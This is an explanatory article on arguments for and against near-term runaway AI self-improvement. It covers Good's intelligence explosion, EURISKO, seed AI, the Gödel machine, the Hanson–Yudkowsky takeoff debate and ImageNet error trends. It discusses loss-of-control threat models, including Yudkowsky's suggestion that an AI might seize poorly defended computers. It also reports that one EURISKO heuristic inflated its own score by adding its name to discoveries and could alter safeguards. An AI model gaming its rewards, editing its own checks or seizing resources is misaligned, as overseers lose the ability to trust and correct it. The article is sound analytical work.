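# Runaway AI Self-Improvement: The Arguments For and Against a Near-Term Catastrophe

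## What runaway self-improvement means

Runaway AI self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors, and progress speeds up until humans lose control of it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it fits years of progress into months or less, they call it an intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. For decades the idea was mostly speculation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems are on track to do most AI research work within a few years, and that an explosion could follow. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading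 AI companies.

People who expect a catastrophe of this kind, and expect it soon, hold four beliefs together:

1. AI improves AI: AI systems do a substantial part of the work of making better AI systems.
2. The gains compound: each improvement speeds up the search for the next one, by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it.
3. This happens soon, within years and not generations.
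4. The result is catastrophic: humans lose control of the systems and suffer enormous harm.

A person can accept some of these four beliefs and reject others. The argument needs all four, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each belief an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all four together about a 41 percent chance.

Critics reject different steps in the chain. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, accepts that intelligent systems may expand their own intelligence but denies that the gains compound explosively. It models a system whose task is prediction and finds the barriers to improvement through better algorithms alone prohibitively high. Prediction is only one ability, however, and the paper does not call its argument decisive. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on AI in scientific discovery,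 accepts that self-improvement could eventually lead to systems beyond human understanding and control, but sees no immediate threat in present methods. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the whole chain seriously, list ways the harm might not happen, such as AI also speeding up safety research.

Whether recursive self-improvement in AI has already begun depends on how the term is defined. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that standard it has already begun, since AI has helped to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic operation in neural networks. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reserves the term for a system that "gets better at getting better". It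 gives an example that falls short of this, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed is run repeatedly on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, but the improvement doesn't run away, because after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

### Symbolic and sub-symbolic systems

A common objection to the idea that AI improves AI is based on the kind of program today's systems are. A symbolic system stores its knowledge in readable symbols, with rules for manipulating them. For example, it might contain the rule "if a vehicle has wings and an engine, it is an airplane". A programmer can notice that this rule leaves out gliders, which have no engine, and correct it. In principle, another program or the system itself could do the same. Early hopes for a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code,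 depended on this readability.

A sub-symbolic system stores its knowledge as learned numbers. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) gives the example of Word2Vec, a neural network that learned from text by predicting missing words and that encodes "airplane" as a list of 300 numbers. The meaning is spread over the whole list, so no single entry contains a fact about engines that someone could correct.

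Neural networks are the standard case. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of numbers A, adds another list b, and applies a fixed function f to the result, giving f(Ax + b). The numbers in A and b, loosely called the weights, determine what the network does. In a network that classifies pictures, the last layer produces a score for each category, and the highest-scoring category is usually the answer. The arithmetic is simple, as *Intersymbolic AI* (2024) points out, but it is nearly impossible to say clearly what any single weight means. Large language models already had up to a trillion weights by 2024.

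People have doubted that a neural network could improve itself. The entry on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, says that neural networks "would have a harder time self-improving" than a purpose-built seed AI. More recently, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a language model gains nothing merely by training on its own output, because imitating itself gives it no standard for telling better from worse. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that lasting self-improvement probably needs a symbolic component that builds explanatory programs and compares them.

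The same paper concedes that a model has a real signal to improve on when it writes faster code and runs it against a trusted performance test. Code is readable text, whatever wrote it, so a network may write a better training program for the next network even if it cannot make sense of its own weights. The label "sub-symbolic" is also a poor guide to what a system can do. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) observes that such networks now produce behaviours that cognitive scientists used to cite as evidence for symbols in the human mind.

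### How a neural network is trained

Training starts with examples, such as photographs with correct labels, and a network whose weights are more or less random. The training program feeds in an example and computes an error by comparing the network's output with the correct answer. In a method called gradient descent, the program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

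An example with one weight shows how training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight w, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises w by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, using backpropagation, which computes all the slopes by working backwards from the output.

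When the results are good enough, engineers stop training and normally freeze the weights. After that, the network turns inputs into outputs without learning from them. If the network is a chatbot, its weights are the same after a conversation as before it.

Humans are involved in almost every step of building an AI system. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by choosing the categories, gathering pictures from the web and paying online workers to check and label them. Competing teams then designed and trained the networks. In any such project, people also pick the measure of error and the step size, and decide when to stop training, whether to release the result and what to build next. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects arguments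 from sceptics who find this human involvement reassuring.

The claim that a neural network "lacks self-directed modification" is true but narrow. The network's weights change constantly during training, but a program that people wrote makes each change, using a rule that people chose. The network itself neither proposes nor judges the changes.

A system can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection but gets no better at anything. He also separates direct recursive self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes to itself, from indirect forms, which can include human scientists working with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that AI agents, people and automated tests could together form an improvement loop, even if no single AI rewrites itself. It cautions that more AI participation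 in research does not by itself show that such a loop exists, because the gains from one cycle must also increase the capacity to make gains in the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies Yampolskiy's levels to current systems, concluded in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

### What the image benchmarks measure

Sceptics often cite past results on classification benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled examples. Researchers score a system by its error rate, the share of examples it labels incorrectly. Three image benchmarks come up repeatedly.

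MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, tests whether a system can read a single handwritten digit from 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the system receives 784 numbers. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits came from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and no writer appears in both sets, so a system can't score well by learning particular people's handwriting.

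CIFAR-10 uses colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels instead of digits. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Telling a cat from a dog at that size is harder than reading a digit, because the animal can face any direction and stand in front of anything.

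ImageNet is much larger. Its yearly competition used ordinary photographs from the web and 1,000 categories, some as similar as two breeds of dog. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the 2012 version had about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for checking progress and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers kept private.

Each ImageNet picture has only one official label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A system that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, but its answer does not match the label. Results are therefore scored in two ways. Under top-1 error, a picture is counted as wrong unless the system's first guess matches the label. Under top-5 error, it is counted as wrong only if none of the system's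 first five guesses matches. A system that guesses "apple" first and "strawberry" second fails on top-1 and passes on top-5. A system's top-5 error can never be higher than its top-1 error and is usually a good deal lower, so comparing one system's top-1 error with another's top-5 error is worthless. The organisers found that both measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

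Error rates on ImageNet fell a long way over the following decade, but even a perfect score would not show whether a system could improve itself. None of these benchmarks measures how well a system can design, train or test another system. Software did improve an AI system in an early experiment on CIFAR-10. One of Krizhevsky's networks had an error rate of 18 percent. The researcher Jasper Snoek then used a search program to choose some of the training settings, a job that people usually did by hand, and the same network design reached 15 percent. The network had not edited itself, and there was still no loop, because a network that is better at recognising images does not help the program search for settings.

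### Steady, exponential and faster growth

The table illustrates what it means for gains to "compound" by comparing three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after one year. The first adds 1 every year. The second grows exponentially, doubling every year. The third also doubles, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, then six months, then three months.

| Years elapsed | Steady | Exponential | Each doubling twice as fast |
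|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 2.875 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

The doubling times in the last column (1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on) add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a version of this argument in 1985. If AIs doing research could keep doubling computer speeds, and ran on the faster computers themselves, the doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed would become infinite at the end of year four.

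No real process reaches this limit. After twenty doublings, the quantity in the table is just over a million, about a minute of the two years remains, and the next doubling has to take thirty seconds. Chan and colleagues note that such models break down at the limit because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The useful question is how far the growth goes before the model fails.

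Hyperbolic growth can continue for centuries. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to the history of world population and found that it reached infinity around the end of 2026. The exact day in their title, Friday 13 November, was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. A population cannot become infinite, but *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) found that world population did follow such a curve from about 1700 to 2000, and only then fell below it. The population rose from about 0.6 billion in 1693 to 8 billion in 2023.

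Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord shows that this happens if each cycle, in which an AI system helps build a better one, always takes some minimum time. Suppose each cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current value. Starting from 1, the quantity goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows faster than any exponential, yet it is finite in every year. Ord therefore thinks growth to infinity is harder to achieve than many economic models imply. In those models, whether AI progress would speed up at all after full automation depends on the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

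## 1965 to 2014: programs expected to rewrite their own code

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, suggested that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would "clearly" follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument more fully:

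1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

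It is fairly safe to conclude that such a machine could design a better one, since humans would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine and it would be a better designer than any human. But an explosion does not follow from that, although Good called this step unquestionable. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, and the percentage gain then halves with each generation. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. If every gain were instead 10 percent, the fiftieth successor would be more than 100 times better than the first machine. Good gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones, and did not say how long each round of design would take.

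Good did answer some lesser objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also responded to a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good pointed out that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

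Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he thought people would teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. His argument did not require the machine to read or rewrite its own code.

### EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules

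Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko, one of the first programs that worked on its own methods. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which explored mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Then it started to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were little use for numbers, and that the program needed to find new ones.

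*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) described the successor program, which stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts and so could apply heuristics to heuristics. In one run, it loosened a successful heuristic by replacing AND with OR in its conditions. The new version was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and added a heuristic against making that kind of change again. Such a heuristic improves the search for further heuristics, which a recursive process requires.

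Lenat took about six years to get the program to edit its rules, called heuristics, without ruining them. At first each rule consisted mainly of two blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, many of them more than a page long. Changes to these blocks almost always produced useless rules. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of labelled slots, each with a known job, such as printing a result or defining a new concept. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, a high percentage of the changes began to work.

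EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and let the program design fleets, simulate battles between them and turn the results into design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. Most of its opponents entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO's fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

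Lenat had a large part in these victories. About every 12 hours of machine time, he read the output, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, adding that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the rules of a game but little that would help a real navy.

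The program was much less successful with its own code. It occasionally improved the code by swapping one basic programming function for a faster one, but most such swaps caused errors. Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would rewrite the code that controlled its work, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". One new heuristic's usefulness score rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put some of the code where EURISKO could not modify it.

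### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the field had given up on EURISKO too soon. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) acknowledged that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but complained that hardly anyone had reused its design. He proposed the seed AI, which he defined as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

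A seed AI would need access to its own code and an understanding of what each part was for. Yudkowsky described several levels of understanding. At the lowest, a program can make code run faster without changing the method, as compilers do when they translate a programmer's code for the machine. At a higher level, a program could recognise that two pieces of code do the same job by different methods, and swap them. At the highest level, the AI could connect the idea of intelligence to its own thought processes, and those processes to particular lines of code. It could then invent a new process and make it work with the others.

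The code also had to come in parts that a weak AI could improve separately. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work on small components, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers. He also wanted to give it a sense for code comparable to human sight. He compared human programmers, who lack this sense, to blind painters drawing one pixel at a time, so he thought an AI that had it might overtake them at programming long before it matched them at anything else.

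Each rewrite was supposed to help indirectly with the next. For example, the AI might improve the memory-retrieval component that its programmers wrote. It would then remember more of what it needs while programming, which might let it improve other components and then improve the memory component again. Yudkowsky warned that a second round of gains does not guarantee a third. He expected the programmers to do nearly all the work while the AI controlled only a few small components.

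Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, which he called "weakly self-improving". Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. In a "strongly self-improving" process, the gains also improve the thing that produces them. He knew of no such process in nature, and did not think one could start from nothing. A seed AI would first need substantial general intelligence, and he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

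He answered the objection that this might never happen by arguing that people who build a human-level AI will have solved the problem of improving its code up to that point. He thought it would be odd if an AI as capable as those people could never learn to do the same job.

This helps explain why LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement predicts that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves. A network has no labelled part for memory or planning that a program could take out, understand and replace. Changing one weight may affect thousands of unrelated answers, much as changing one line did in Lenat's page-long blocks of code. But the entry makes the same prediction about Cyc, Lenat's later project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, whose contents were readable. The reason it gives is that nobody had designed either kind of system to improve itself,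 and it cites no experiment on this.

### Self-changing networks and the Gödel machine

In 1993, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a neural network with extra inputs for reading its own weights and extra outputs for changing them. The weights it can change include those that control the changes, so in principle it can learn a new way of learning. The method requires no interpretation of the weights, by a human or by the network, as long as training favours changes that lead to better results. Schmidhuber offered the design mainly as a theoretical possibility, and it did not lead to runaway improvement.

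His Gödel machine of 2003 took the opposite approach to uncertainty, because it changes nothing until it has a proof. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known of its surroundings. When the search finds a proof that switching to some new code now would serve the goal better than keeping the old code and searching further, the machine makes the switch. It can replace any part of itself this way, including the proof-searching program.

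The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than the alternatives, including waiting, so it will not accept a small gain now if it can prove that doing so would prevent a larger one later. It would also reject the kind of rule that caused so much trouble in EURISKO, a heuristic that merely raised its own score, provided the axioms stated the real goal correctly.

LessWrong's entry on seed AI calls the Gödel machine a rigorous specification for such a system, but it has serious practical drawbacks. Searching through proofs is extremely slow, and few useful changes to a complicated program come with a proof that they will help, so engineers normally find out by trying them. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that, for any given set of axioms, some true statements can't be proved, so the machine might never adopt some changes that would improve it.

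### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the speed of takeoff

Even if a program could improve itself, one project might not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. They used "foom" to mean a very fast, local takeoff, in which a single AI or a small team goes from insignificance to dominance.

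Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He accepted that tools improve one another and thought such loops contribute to ordinary economic growth. But he argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

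Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. They were years ahead of everyone else, yet they did not become radically more productive, even at improving their own tools, and they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that competitors copy one another's advances, so a leader's advantage tends to shrink.

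Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak because better tools helped the team but left their brains unchanged. An AI would be improving its own mind, and it might also seize poorly defended computers on the internet and keep them from its rivals. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process capable of significant progress on other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself. Anything in between, he thought, would require returns that diminished at exactly the right rate.

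Hanson and Yudkowsky had been drawing different lessons from EURISKO for years. In a 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, Hanson cited Lenat's conclusion that most of the big gains had already been made and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat was wrong, because he had succeeded with one big insight and then failed at Cyc with many small ones. In the 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky attributed EURISKO's eventual halt to a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

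Neither had much evidence. Engelbart's case shows that a head start in self-improving tools is not enough when humans do the thinking, but it is weak evidence about a system that can also do the thinking. Yudkowsky's claim that steady progress is improbable is hard to reconcile with the world economy, which reinvests its gains to grow further and had been growing roughly exponentially for decades. Hanson was still defending his view years later in *How Different AGI Software*, written after AI had made rapid progress at the board game Go. He maintained that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference but that most value comes from "many small lumps".

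### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute quantitative by asking how much additional intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He credited the philosopher David Chalmers with stating the premise missing from Good's argument, that a given increase in a designer's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

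Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way, counting zero for the many that escape or are absorbed without splitting an atom. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

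The speed of the reaction also depended on the generation time, the time taken to go once round the loop. With a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. In Fermi's pile it doubled in two minutes, so each generation took about a tenth of a second. Generations were that slow because the reaction could not grow without the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have brought the reaction under control in time.

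Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing from the analogy. He used it to sort existing opinions about AI into three groups:

| Returns | Reason for expecting them | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Each equal gain in performance takes many times more work than the last | The improvements fizzle out, and AI changes little |
| k slightly above 1 | The whole economy reinvests its gains, and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up over time, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year |
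| k well above 1, with short generations | An AI can reinvest in its own size, speed and methods, as humans never could | One system pulls far ahead of everyone |

The paper gives a formula for the pessimistic case, in which an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only the natural logarithm of w. For 1,000 units of work, the gain is about 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its effort and tries again, the result is 6.915, and it hardly changes after that because each improvement makes almost no difference to the next attempt.

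Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Part of his case was that evolution had not needed longer and longer periods to produce large gains in our ancestors' intelligence. But he admitted that nobody understood how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he asked researchers to write down their assumptions as curves they could check against history. The paper's announcement calls the minimal conditions for starting an explosion a "great open uncertainty".

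Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offered a simpler formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Early on, humans supply nearly all the effort. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of it. After that, making the system more intelligent also increases optimisation power.

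Suppose that the AI is doing all the work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Each time intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | The rate of improvement | Growth is |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | stays the same | steady |
| stays the same | doubles | exponential |
| halves | quadruples | faster than exponential, each doubling taking half as long as the last |

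Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low at the crucial stage, for example if one missing insight had been holding a system back, or if plenty of unused computing power were already available. He concluded that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. The formula does not establish this by itself, because it has no agreed unit for intelligence and is compatible with recalcitrance rising steeply, as several later critics expected.

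### What nobody had tested

Most of these writers pictured a system that improves by changing itself. A seed AI rewrites its own code, and the Gödel machine improves only by doing so. Hanson described his opponents' view in the same way, writing that some people expect a local explosion soon after an AI "can usefully modify its own mental architecture" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

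Some arguments did not assume that an AI would rewrite its own code. Good relied on one machine designing another, and Bostrom's formula applies whether a system edits itself or builds a successor. Even Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allows for an AI that grows by buying or stealing more hardware. But people who held the seed AI view thought an unreadable neural network was a poor candidate for runaway improvement.

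No experiment from the period supported that conclusion. EURISKO showed that a program has trouble rewriting code that is not divided into small, understandable parts. It could not show that an AI can produce a better AI only by rewriting itself. Researchers began to abandon that assumption around 2015, when neural networks started to help design and train other networks.

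## 2010 to 2021: falling error rates on image classification

While writers debated programs that would rewrite themselves, people were building neural networks that got steadily better at recognising pictures. Sceptics cite this record because the gains seem to shrink every year, though whether they did depends on how one measures them.

### The winning error rates

The ImageNet competition included a classification contest every year from 2010 to 2017. The table gives the winner's top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of the system's five guesses was correct. *ILSVRC2017 overview*, the organisers' closing slides (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), charts the winning error for each year. Russakovsky and colleagues and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) give more exact figures for most years.

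| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous winner's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 26% | 2 | 8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 10 | 37% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 5 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest.

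Progress nearly stopped after 2015 judging by the third column, but the fourth column is less clear, since the 2017 winner removed a quarter of the remaining error, a much bigger share than the 2011 winner did. Between 2010 and 2017 the winning error rate fell by a factor of 12.5, from one photograph in 3.5 to one in 44, halving about every 23 months. The organisers then dropped the classification contest because it had little left to measure.

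The two older benchmarks followed a similar course. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was nearly solved before ImageNet existed. A list of results kept by LeCun and colleagues shows the error falling from 0.7 percent in 1998 to 0.23 percent in 2012, or 23 digits out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) reported an error of about 20 percent for the best system. The best system tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) had an error of 1.6 percent.

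### Where the human figure comes from

The usual figure for human performance on ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1 percent, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute. On the same images GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8 percent. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12 percent of 258 images wrong. In nearly half of those cases, the second annotator had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

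The human annotators and the network made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the first annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 dog breeds in the data. GoogLeNet had much less trouble with dogs, but it often missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, a mistake the first annotator never made.

Untrained people do much worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, asked five people to try the task with no time limit. Their accuracy ranged from 74 to 89 percent, with a median of 81 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). AI passed that median in 2012 and the trained annotator in 2015.

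The second of these dates is less certain than it sounds. One network reached an error rate of 4.94 percent in 2015, and ResNet then won that year's contest with 3.57 percent. But the human error rate of 5.1 percent represents only about 77 mistakes on 1,500 images, and chance alone could easily shift it by a percentage point. That could account for the earlier network's lead, though ResNet's is too big to be luck. Even so, ResNet beat only one person with a few hours of practice, and a pair of people might have done better. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but five, or 2.4 percent. That is the lowest error rate the pair could have achieved together, because they would have had to choose the right answer every time they disagreed.

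### AlexNet and the trend before it

The largest fall in percentage points came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won with an error of 16.4 percent. The runner-up used older methods and got 26.2 percent. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns at every position in a picture. By 2014 all the leading teams used convolutional networks.

A sudden jump like this is relevant to Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute about big and small insights. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how far ahead of the earlier trend the network was. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error rate fell by a little over two percentage points. At that pace, reaching 16.4 percent would have taken about four more years. AlexNet reached it in one year, about three years early.

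How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend depends on how error is measured. AI Impacts doubted that error rates should fall by the same number of percentage points each year, since going from 50 percent to 49 ought to be easier than going from 2 percent to 1. It therefore repeated the test using the logarithm of the error rate, which put AlexNet four years ahead, and the number of images per error, which put it six years ahead. None of its estimates reached ten years, the size of break it was testing for.

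This is a weak test because, as AI Impacts points out, two earlier contests do not make much of a trend. If the 2011 winner had scored 24 percent instead of 26, the first calculation would put AlexNet less than a year ahead. AlexNet made far fewer mistakes than the runner-up, which had the same training photographs and the same deadline. That gap is better evidence that one design made a big difference.

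### Why gains shrink near the ceiling

Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as a system gets close. The 2015 winner had only 3.57 points left to gain. If researchers start with an error of 28 percent and halve it every two years, the gains are 14 points, then 7, then 3.5. Within a decade the curve looks flat, although the error is still halving at the same rate. Near 100 percent, a benchmark also stops distinguishing good systems from much better ones, just as a test of the times tables cannot distinguish a competent adult from a great mathematician.

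The logarithm of the error has no such ceiling, because halving the error always counts as the same amount of progress. In 2017 a blogger who had written that image recognition was slowing down tried this scale and withdrew the claim. The negative logarithm of the error rose over time on six other image benchmarks, with the possible exception of MNIST. Some of those lines were clearly straight, and the ImageNet line looked straight too. A straight line means that errors fall exponentially. It shows no sign of the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would require, in which each halving comes sooner than the last.

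Wrong labels in test sets make error rates less reliable, whatever scale is used. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five online workers. They found that 0.15 percent of MNIST's test labels were wrong, as were 0.54 percent of CIFAR-10's and 5.8 percent of ImageNet's. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the software didn't flag. The MNIST figure amounts to 15 wrong labels, while the best system in 2012 made only 23 apparent mistakes.

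If about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a system whose first guess is always right will score about 94 percent. To score higher, it would have to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, which is possible because the training labels came from the same process and reflect the same habits. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found strong signs that systems were doing this. They used existing systems to suggest labels for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, had five people judge the doubtful ones, and accepted several labels for a picture that showed several things.

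Some of the late progress on ImageNet came from systems getting better at predicting which label the labellers would choose. For example, most pictures of desktop computers also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is a separate ImageNet category. A system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the official label about 30 percent of the time. Two of the leading systems matched it 71 percent of the time, so they had apparently learned which object the labellers tended to choose. Among the less accurate half of the systems, which were mostly older, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels. Among the more accurate half, the gain was only 0.51 points.

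### New photographs, old labelling habits

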